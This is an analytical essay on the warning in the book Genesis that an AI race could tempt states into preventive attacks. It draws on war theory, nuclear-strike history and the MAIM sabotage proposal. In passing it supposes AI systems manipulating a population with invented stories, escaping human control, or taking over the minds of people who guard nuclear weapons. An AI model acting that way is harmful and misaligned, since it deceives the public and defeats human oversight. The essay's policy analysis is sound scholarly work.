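# The warning in Genesis that fear of a rival's AI lead could lead states to strike first

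## What does Genesis say about an AI lead and the temptation to attack?

In *Genesis* (2024), Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt consider how artificial intelligence may change politics, war, the economy and science as machines come to outthink people. They argue that a race to build the first superintelligent machine would make every contender fear the others. The book makes a narrower claim than the warning readers often take from it, that a state afraid of losing the race might attack before it lost. The word "preemptive" often accompanies that warning, but its connection to the book is doubtful.

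Kissinger was US secretary of state under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford and had written about nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Mundie was Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer until 2014. Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, aged 100. According to Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt recalls that Kissinger finished the last chapter the week before he died. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Schmidt and Mundie completed the manuscript after his death. Hachette Book Group lists the sale date of *Genesis* as 19 November 2024. The title page also credits Eleanor Runde, and the historian Niall Ferguson wrote the foreword.

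The argument about the race is in chapter 5, "Security", which begins on p. 109. Chapter 8, "Strategy", begins on p. 183 and discusses how people should live alongside AIs, including whether people will become more like AIs or AIs more like people. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), a shorter version of the security chapter, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in the month the book was published, and Eric Vandenbroeck has reposted the text. The essay follows the chapter closely. It includes the sentences that *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes from pp. 109, 115 and 128, and a passage that Losey quotes from the chapter's last pages. But an important sentence on p. 118 of the book has no counterpart in the essay.

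### The terms

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, leaving all of them more exposed. It can arise even when no state intends harm. Because states have no authority above them, each one arms in case of attack. Its neighbours cannot be sure what the arms are for, so they arm too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), is the classic treatment.

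Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *Foreign Affairs* essay defines it more loosely as "a hypothetical AI more intelligent than a human", a definition that a much weaker system could meet.

A preemptive strike is an attack by a state that believes the other side is about to attack, as when it bombs warplanes that are fueling for take-off. A preventive strike, such as bombing a half-built reactor, comes earlier. The attacker faces no imminent attack but expects its rival to be much stronger later, and prefers to fight now. Most scenarios in which a state attacks because of a rival's AI lead involve preventive strikes, since the rival has not yet prepared to attack anyone.

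### From a small lead to worst-case planning

Genesis starts its argument with leaders' belief that even an "incremental tactical advantage" might decide a future war, and that AI could provide one. It reports this belief without endorsing it.

Schmidt went further than the book at a Harvard forum about it on 18 November 2024. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, could work as "AI scientists" and speed up research, so the first country to build it would enjoy "a very, very profound advantage". The Harvard Crimson (2024) also quoted him as saying that "even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified". In the fuller quotation in Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), he attributed this to "the change in slope".

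Some invented numbers make the phrase easier to follow. Two programmes each advance one step a month, and the leader is three months, or three steps, ahead. The leader then builds machines that can do research, and its pace rises to three steps a month. The follower takes three months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader advances nine steps. The follower is still three months behind, but the distance has tripled and will keep growing if the pace of research keeps rising. The change in slope does not settle whether nine steps of research would give the leader the power to defeat a nuclear-armed rival.

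Genesis places the danger in the period before the first superintelligence arrives, when "a security dilemma of existential nature awaits" (p. 112). It argues that whoever acquired such a machine might want, before anything else, to make sure that nobody else got one. The same actor could reasonably assume that its rival, facing the same doubts and stakes, was considering the same move. A government could therefore come to fear its rival without evidence of a hostile plan, just by imagining itself in the rival's position.

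The aggressor in this passage is the leading state, which has superintelligence and wants to keep others from getting it. In the popular version of the warning, the state that is falling behind attacks before the gap becomes permanent. The authors' reasoning does imply a motive for that state, because anyone who expects a rival to block their progress has reason to act while they still can, but the essay never draws that conclusion.

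The sentence on p. 112 of *Genesis* counts down through years, months, weeks and days to the arrival of the first superintelligence. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* doubts this countdown because it implies a threshold so sharp that people could assign it to a particular day. The objection is a good one, and the book's own account of how hard AI progress is to measure strengthens it. If nobody can say when a machine has reached superintelligence, the leader may not know that it has won, and a rival may wrongly believe that it has lost.

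Much of the essay's discussion of the race is about measuring progress. Developers already train the largest models on secure networks cut off from the rest of the internet, and some executives expect the work to move sooner or later into bunkers with their own nuclear reactors. Companies and states may "go dark" and stop publishing research, partly to keep it from malicious users and partly to hide how fast they are moving. Others may deliberately publish misleading research, with AI helping to fabricate it.

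Genesis offers a precedent from 1942. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing papers on atomic fission, and he correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb. It is an odd example of successful concealment, because the silence gave the programme away. But Flyorov could not tell from the silence how far the Americans had got, which is what a government in a race most wants to know.

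Openness would solve only part of the problem. A larger model is not always better, and many small, specialised systems might neutralise a big one, much as a swarm of drones could disable an aircraft carrier without sinking it. Strength in one field of AI may depend on different things from strength in another. A sudden breakthrough could also put a trailing rival ahead, no matter how many months behind it had seemed. The essay therefore concludes that any advantage "as ordinarily calculated may be illusory".

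That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the starting point. If a lead may be illusory, it is unclear why a small one should be decisive. The two claims are consistent only if the argument is that leaders believe small margins decide wars and cannot tell whether they are ahead or behind. A state could then act on a lead that does not exist. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that AI really will give its first owner mastery over everyone else.

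*Genesis* says one could hardly blame governments for "maximum paranoia and suspicion" when leaders can trust neither their intelligence services nor their instincts. Each contender at the frontier would plan for the worst case and put speed and secrecy before safety. Leaders might come to fear that there is no second place. Mitchell Reiss, a former American diplomat who reviewed the book for *The Spectator*, describes this as a fear of "perpetual servitude" (Reiss (2025), *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*). Under this pressure, leaders might deploy AI too early to deter outside interference.

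Lindsay, who works on cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, thinks the whole chapter is "riddled with contradiction". Genesis says that no leader can trust even solid intelligence (p. 115), but also that machines kill with great precision and little uncertainty (p. 128). It says that AI will become a key determinant of world order (p. 109), but also that it is a destabilising force (p. 124). Lindsay points out that a writer can derive anything from contradictory premises.

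The charge is only partly fair. A missile can hit its target exactly even when the estimate behind the launch is badly wrong, so pp. 115 and 128 are compatible. Together they describe a dangerous world in which attacks are easy to carry out but hard to justify on good evidence. Lindsay's broader complaint, that AI firms and defence contractors gain from talk of a race the other side might win, is stronger. Schmidt disclosed in *TIME* in November 2025 that he is an investor in the AI company Anthropic. This does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to ask for more support than the chapter's analogies provide.

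### Sabotage, disinformation and data centres

The hostile acts described in the essay begin "short of war", with a superintelligent AI that could "subvert, undermine, and block a competing program". The model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that came to light in 2010 and may have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. AI could make such malware far more potent and disguise it, so that the other side's scientists would waste their time on false leads. *Genesis* includes this threat too, according to Publishers Weekly, whose review highlights supercharged computer viruses aimed at an enemy's digital infrastructure.

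Disguised weapons create a risk that Genesis does not spell out. A laboratory that knows they exist may mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. Training runs often fail for mundane reasons, and such a failure could then look like the start of an attack.

Another method works on the public. An AI skilled at exploiting weaknesses in human psychology could take over a rival country's media and flood them with invented stories, alarming enough to turn the population against any further AI development. The attacker would never touch the programme itself. It would let the rival's own citizens demand a halt. (An awkward side effect, in a country where many people already have sincere worries about AI, is that officials could dismiss those worries as foreign manipulation.)

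Later, in discussing how AI will change warfare in general, the essay says that people may no longer be the main targets. Territory alone seems unlikely to provoke "AI aggression", it says, but data centres and other critical digital infrastructure "certainly could", and a side would surrender once it could no longer protect its technological assets. This makes data centres a plausible cause of conflict, but the passage does not predict that a state would bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from winning the race, a possibility that Schmidt raised in 2025.

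Genesis comes closest to linking an AI lead to open war in a passage on inequality between states. If some countries adopted AI at the highest level more readily than others, the world would become far less predictable and could see "an uncontrollable explosion of external conflicts". The essay doesn't specify who would start these conflicts or why, so the attacker might be a strong state using its advantage or a weak one acting while it still can.

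The book is starker about where the race might end. On p. 118, in the sentence missing from the essay, the authors say that if the future is a competition to reach one unquestionably dominant intelligence, humanity will probably either "lose control of an existential race among multiple actors" or suffer "supreme hegemony by a victor unharnessed by traditional checks and balances", as Lindsay quotes them. In the first outcome nobody can steer or stop the contest, and in the second no coalition can restrain the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the second outcome as a move from anarchy, which in political science means a world without a ruler, to hierarchy. The same paper warns that an arms race could also make humanity lose control of AI itself, whereas the passage on p. 118 is about losing control of the race.

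Genesis presents the two bad endings on p. 118 as the results of a winner-takes-all race, but it does not expect the world to have a single winner. "We believe there will not be just one supreme AI", it says in a passage that Losey cites to p. 120. It expects several superior intelligences in different places, which might hold one another in balance. Summaries that quote p. 118 without p. 120 make the book sound more fatalistic than it is. Leaders might still run the race as if there could be only one winner, and they would then feel all the paranoia described on the earlier pages.

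### Who spoke of "preemptive" conflict?

The word "preemptive" appears in a list of key points from the Harvard forum, though not in the *Foreign Affairs* essay. At the forum, Schmidt talked with Graham Allison, a scholar of US–China relations and former dean of the Harvard Kennedy School. In the list, written by Dasha Zhukauskaite, a student associate at Russia Matters, Allison warns that a country with a lead in AGI could extend it through faster innovation and perhaps destabilise the balance of power. The next sentence reads: "Such competition risks preemptive conflicts if one side fears being permanently disadvantaged."

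That sentence has no quotation marks, named speaker or page reference to the book. Its position suggests that Zhukauskaite was still paraphrasing Allison, though it could be her own interpretation. The Harvard Crimson covered the same event and reported Schmidt's remarks on small leads and on keeping AI away from the decision to launch an attack, but nothing about preemption. "Preemption" is also a loose label for an attack motivated by fear of permanent disadvantage, which is preventive war unless the state also believes that an attack against it is coming.

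Online summaries of the book do not help much. survival8's *The AI Arms Race and the Future of Security* (2026), a blogger's digest of chapter 5, describes a state that believes its rival is close to superintelligence and feels pressure to act "quickly, even recklessly". The next sentence is about speed and secrecy crowding out safety, though out of context the quoted words could be read as a warning about attack. Life Beyond the Covers' *Genesis* (2026) is even less reliable because it describes nine chapters, while the book has eight, with different titles.

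No explicit passage on preemptive or preventive strikes has been found in *Genesis*. The essay contains none, but the chapter may, since the sentence on p. 118 shows that it includes material missing from the essay. The page-numbered quotations in Lindsay and Losey include no such passage. Reiss opens his review by wondering whether the months before August 1914 felt like this, but the comparison is his own and he mentions no such passage either. A year after the book was published, Schmidt wrote in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* about cyberattacks, the spread of powerful models and the loss of human control, but did not mention first strikes. On this evidence, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt wrote about sabotage, paranoia and reckless haste, but the phrase "preemptive conflicts" comes from a report of a conversation about their book.

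## Would a state that is falling behind have reason to strike first?

*Genesis* never explicitly explains why a trailing state might attack. Political scientists usually take the reasoning from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why rational leaders fight wars at all. War is destructive, so two states that could foresee its result would both gain by agreeing to something like that result without fighting.

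Part of his answer is that leaders know things about their own strength that their rivals do not, and often have an interest in misleading those rivals. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. A government that hides its AI progress creates much the same problem.

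A declining state also has reason to strike first because of the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Once it is stronger, it will have reason to demand more, and the weaker state will have to give way. The declining state therefore compares a war now with the peace it will have to accept later. This problem arises even if the declining state doesn't expect an attack, the rising state is neither greedy nor secretive, and each side understands the other perfectly. *Genesis*, by contrast, attributes the danger mainly to suspicion.

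Fearon separates preventive war from preemption, which he illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would willingly shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. States are in this position only when the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined costs of war to both sides, and Fearon doubts that leaders believed it did even in July 1914. He thinks preventive motives have mattered more. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism underlies both kinds of war.

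Germany had a preventive motive for war in 1914. Its leaders feared Russia's growing military power and what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. But Fearon does not blame the war on this logic alone. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of a stronger Russia made them more willing to risk war.

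*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one state achieves superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. By Fearon's definitions, most of that risk is of preventive war.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers but follows the structure of Fearon's model. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year before, so holding it for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5. From next year, when its rival's AI programme succeeds, that probability drops to 0.1 and stays there. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

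Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 10 − c, or 5 − c.

To avoid war, the rival can offer at most the whole prize for this year, worth 1. From next year it will concede only what the declining state could win by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 10 − c, or nothing if that is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − c), which is less than the value of attacking now whenever c is below 4. Attacking can be rational even if the state's losses from the war equal almost four years of the entire prize.

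That assumes the state knows its rival will pull ahead. Suppose instead that the alarm may be false, in which case the state is left with half of the prize forever, worth 5. The state must then weigh the gain from stopping a real threat against the waste of fighting when there is none.

| Cost of war (c) | Attacking is worth | Waiting is worth, if the alarm is true | Waiting is worth, if it is false | Attack pays if the alarm is more likely to be true than |
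|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 75% |

The more a state stands to lose from a war, the more evidence it needs to justify starting one. *Genesis* stresses that governments may have very poor evidence about a rival's progress in AI. That doubt is a good reason not to start a war that would do the attacker great harm. It restrains a state much less if the state expects to lose little by attacking, as it might with covert sabotage.

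The model also overstates the attacker's gain, because in it war settles the matter for good. A strike on data centres may only delay a rival, who can rebuild. If it postpones the rival's lead by two years, and the attacker enjoys the whole prize in the meantime, the gain is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. An attacker that would lose 2 by striking would therefore be making a mistake even if the alarm were certainly true.

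### Nuclear retaliation

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to remove a well-prepared nuclear state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to respond to a nuclear attack with devastating retaliation. If he is right, reaching AGI first would not suddenly enable a state to conquer such a rival, and fear of coming second would not justify striking first.

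His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. An AI boom that made the United States vastly richer would not change that.

To escape retaliation, the owner of an AGI would need either a strike that disarmed its rival or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons more or less at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the operation under realistic conditions. The rival could protect its command systems from hacking by cutting them off from outside networks ("air-gapping"). It could get around a perfect missile shield by delivering its bombs in other ways, such as by underwater drone or smuggling. Fearon's chapter points out that governments fail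 to keep out huge volumes of drugs. It also reports a suggestion that countries worried about AI finding their submarines at sea could keep them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

Air gaps are the weakest of these defences. Stuxnet, the worm that *Genesis* uses as its model of sabotage, reached Iranian machines that had no internet connection. The lack of realistic testing is harder to overcome. A superintelligent planner could run better simulations, but it would have no real nuclear exchange to check them against, and a leader who relied on them would be risking the country's cities.

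Fearon's argument implies different values for two numbers in the worked example. War against a nuclear state could cost far more than 4, even more than the whole prize. And the declining state's chance of winning need not fall so far if it can still threaten its rival's cities. Had that chance fallen only from 0.5 to 0.45, the state would have done better to wait than to attack, whatever the cost of war.

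He accepts that a lead would matter, because AI could improve a state's chances in a first strike enough to set off a new arms race or sharpen fears in a crisis. Better targeting might help China disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. A nuclear power that fell behind might therefore have to accept a worse peace than the present one, but it would be much better than the "perpetual servitude" that Reiss describes.

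The argument is weaker for states without nuclear weapons, which lack this protection. It also assumes that AGI could not do something stranger, such as take control of the minds of the people who guard the weapons. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to that possibility, and adds that if it happened, nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems. More broadly, he complains that governments have no way to choose between policies if people in the debate assume that AGI can do anything physics allows.

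### What leaders believe

A reassuring analysis can prevent a war only if leaders accept it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection that decisions to attack depend more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it is or what it can do. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces.

Mueller regards preventive attack as the path to war most relevant to the race. The attacker could be the state falling behind, or a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep its advantage, which is the case *Genesis* describes. He also says China might not attack at all, because it could let American firms do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results and hope to put them to better use. If China bombed the laboratories, it would destroy the research it meant to copy.

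Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can hide or harden its data centres, defend them, and spread its capacity over many sites. But it has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. Even poor odds may not deter an attacker that would lose almost nothing by trying.

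Punishment means threatening to do an attacker more harm than the attack is worth. The threat is plausible against a missile barrage, which no state could launch anonymously. It is much less plausible against a cyberattack whose source is uncertain or one too small to justify a war. Threatening to hit the attacker's AI programme in return may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might be glad to see both programmes wrecked.

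Reassurance means making it more attractive not to attack, and it comes closest to addressing the commitment problem itself. In Fearon's 1995 model, a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. European powers sometimes compensated one another with territory for this purpose. For AI, Mueller mentions joint development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese firms. But sharing technology may also help a rival to attack, and a state cannot protect its data centres as well as possible while leaving them vulnerable to prove its good faith.

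He advises a country that leads the race not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces, which would take little effort. He has in mind remarks like Schmidt's at Harvard about a "very, very profound advantage" for the first country, and companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to make more of them.

### The nuclear record

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear programmes, and historians know about some of the attacks that leaders considered and rejected.

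In the early 1960s, US officials expected China to get the bomb soon. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the American response from newly declassified documents. According to the National Security Archive (2001), Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary raids, and his aides discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, lists tactical nuclear weapons among the options. One official raised an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear sites, which Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) interprets as a bombing, possibly arranged with Moscow.

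The debate continued under President Johnson in 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. American officials sounded out the Soviet Union, which was not interested.

State Department analysts doubted that a Chinese bomb would change much. In a study from October 1963, which the National Security Archive describes, they accepted that it would have "direct military value" to China, but as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the department's view that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably. China tested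 its first bomb in 1964, and the United States did not attack. The analysts had in effect told their government that its odds would not fall far, and Fearon makes the same argument about AGI.

Israel made the opposite choice in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor supplied by France. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. The target was unusually convenient because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and its programme had one main chokepoint, so a single raid could delay it. France then refused to give the programme further help. But the Belfer Center warns that such attacks can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, it missed some nuclear plants because it did not know where they were.

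Single cases can support conflicting lessons, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests linked attacks and plans to earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and divergent foreign-policy interests. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but does not test the theory.

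The study found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation deterred attackers, but this counts less against Fearon's case because the targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann gives a few examples involving countries that could, and these are more relevant to the United States and China. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites during the border crisis of 1969, but neither government attacked. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, during a war, but missed by a long way.

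Past attacks on nuclear facilities had limited effects. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 of them between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime raids caused modest delays, and wartime raids achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where to aim. The most effective strikes came well before the threat was imminent, when international law gives them the least support. The same would probably hold for AI, and the best time to strike would also be when a government had the least evidence that its rival was going to win.

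In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, Israel's raid on Iraq and its 2007 raid on Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Iran had dispersed its facilities and partly because it had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct fire the year before, so the case fits the finding about violent conflict, but it also shows that dispersal does not always deter an attacker.

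China and the United States fought each other in Korea and have many conflicting interests, so they meet some of the conditions for an attack. But both have nuclear arsenals, and America's AI industry has no single chokepoint like Osirak. On this record, a large open strike by either country against the other looks unlikely, and sabotage looks much more likely.

### Is the race real?

All this assumes that AGI is possible and that *Genesis* describes its dangers coherently, and Lindsay denies both. He objects to the book's clash between ignorance and certainty, and to its description of AI as bringing both order and chaos, both anarchy and hegemony.

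These are mostly alternatives or conditions. The two endings on p. 118, for instance, are possible results of the same contest. The passage on p. 124 calls AI destabilising but ties the danger to its emergence "if unmanaged", and a technology that helps to determine world order can also upset the present one. Lindsay's complaint is stronger if it is about prediction, because *Genesis* attaches no probabilities to its endings, and almost any future short of calm would seem to confirm the book.

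Lindsay makes a bolder claim about AGI, meaning a single system that exceeds human cognition in every area. He puts the chance that it will appear by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He expects AI to keep beating people at specific tasks, such as chess. But he argues that computers "don't give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland. Because they have no stake in the world, he says, they cannot supply the judgement and commitment that war and politics depend on.

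The odds look much too low in late 2026. General-purpose models now do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). None of this meets Lindsay's definition, which requires a system to match or surpass people in every area. But the comparison with chess programs no longer fits, because those programs could only play chess. A machine can also speed up weapons research or break into a rival's network without caring about anything.

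Even if Lindsay's doubts about AGI are right, a government that does not share them could still go to war to stop a rival from building it. He lists "miscalculation based on great expectations for AI" among the real problems for national security.

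## How does the warning compare with other arguments about AI races and war?

Four months after *Genesis* came out, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper begins with the same fear, that one state will acquire a superintelligence and dominate the rest. In *Genesis*, rivals who sabotage each other's programmes deepen the general suspicion, but *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance has little reason to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

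### From spying to bombing

Under MAIM, rivals start by spying on a project to learn how far it has got. If what they find alarms them, insiders or hackers can quietly tamper with the training run so the finished system performs badly. Open cyberattacks come next, for instance on a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it. Physical strikes on data centres are a last resort. A government that suffers the milder attacks learns that its rivals are serious while it can still stop or negotiate.

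Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why sabotage is feasible. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to move underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

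For the arrangement to be stable, rivals must not only be vulnerable but also see enough of each other's progress to avoid striking in error, and have some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They want governments to discuss such lines and, in time, to use inspections as well as spying. They also advise against fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, so each state would have to leave some of its most valuable research exposed to its enemies.

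All this requires leaders to judge a rival's progress well enough to decide when to attack. *Genesis*, which Schmidt also co-wrote, expresses doubt that they can.

Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage "preemption" and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions it is preventive, because no attack is imminent. They would reply that a bid for superintelligence is an imminent threat, and that other states could consider it an act of war. But if building superintelligence counts as aggression, a government can describe almost any strike on an AI laboratory as self-defence.

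The idea of bombing data centres is older than either work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *TIME* in 2023 that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a passage that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes. Yudkowsky wanted such strikes to enforce an international moratorium on frontier AI because he feared an AI that nobody could control. The race in *Genesis* starts instead from the fear of an AI that a rival controls.

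### Which state would attack?

In 2025 Schmidt told the argument as a story in a TED talk and again in June at his AI+ Expo in Washington. In the story, a country is only six months behind the leader in AI, but progress is about to accelerate so steeply that the country will never catch up. It tries to steal the leader's code, then to sabotage the leader's model. If both fail, it considers bombing the leader's data centres. Goldman's *Fortune* article, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (2025), reported the bombing scenario but wrongly traced MAIM to *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Schmidt, Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MAIM in March 2025.

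These talks, in which the trailing state attacks, are a better source than *Genesis* for the popular version of the warning.

But the leading state, which is the aggressor in the book, may be the more likely attacker. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies them to AGI. Its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a monopolist already has AGI to fight with, while a state that is behind must attack a strong rival based on a forecast that the rival will gain a monopoly.

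*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says other governments may fear "trampling," in which the United States uses a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their countries' survival. It warns that this fear may tempt them into preventive conflict, even though a demanding set of technical conditions would have to hold before anyone gained such an advantage.

Rendall and colleagues, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They add that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control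 of it.

There is a little evidence on how such beliefs affect advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. A more aggressive response need not be an attack, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the results. Still, the newsletter Import AI saw a dilemma in RAND's work on preventive attack, because teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

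### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
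- If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
- If that happens, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more.

The same numbers also give a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. The chance of an effective attack is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and the United States does not back down in 40 per cent of those cases. This is not the probability of war, since Washington might repair the damage and carry on. But effective sabotage brings a confrontation in two cases for every three in which it brings restraint.

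Delaney collects objections to each claim, without endorsing them all. China may not expect to lose everything because, as Fearon argues, even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. China may also fear retaliation, or count on copying American models before the gap grows too wide. If the United States enlarges its training runs gradually, no single moment will seem to justify an attack. Washington might also think China is bluffing, or move its research into hardened underground sites.

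Hendrycks and Khoja's reply predates his review and answers an earlier post he wrote with Peter Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The post contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable red line. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can deter too. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur, because the prospect of a ruined project is discouraging no matter who would ruin it.

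The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice if it went down, whereas AI research can shift gradually from humans to machines. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. If they are right, the world may cross the red line without any government being sure when.

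Some analysts at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI programme, because it would lose much the same thing by giving the programme up as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They attribute this danger to the race, however, and argue that MAIM reduces it.

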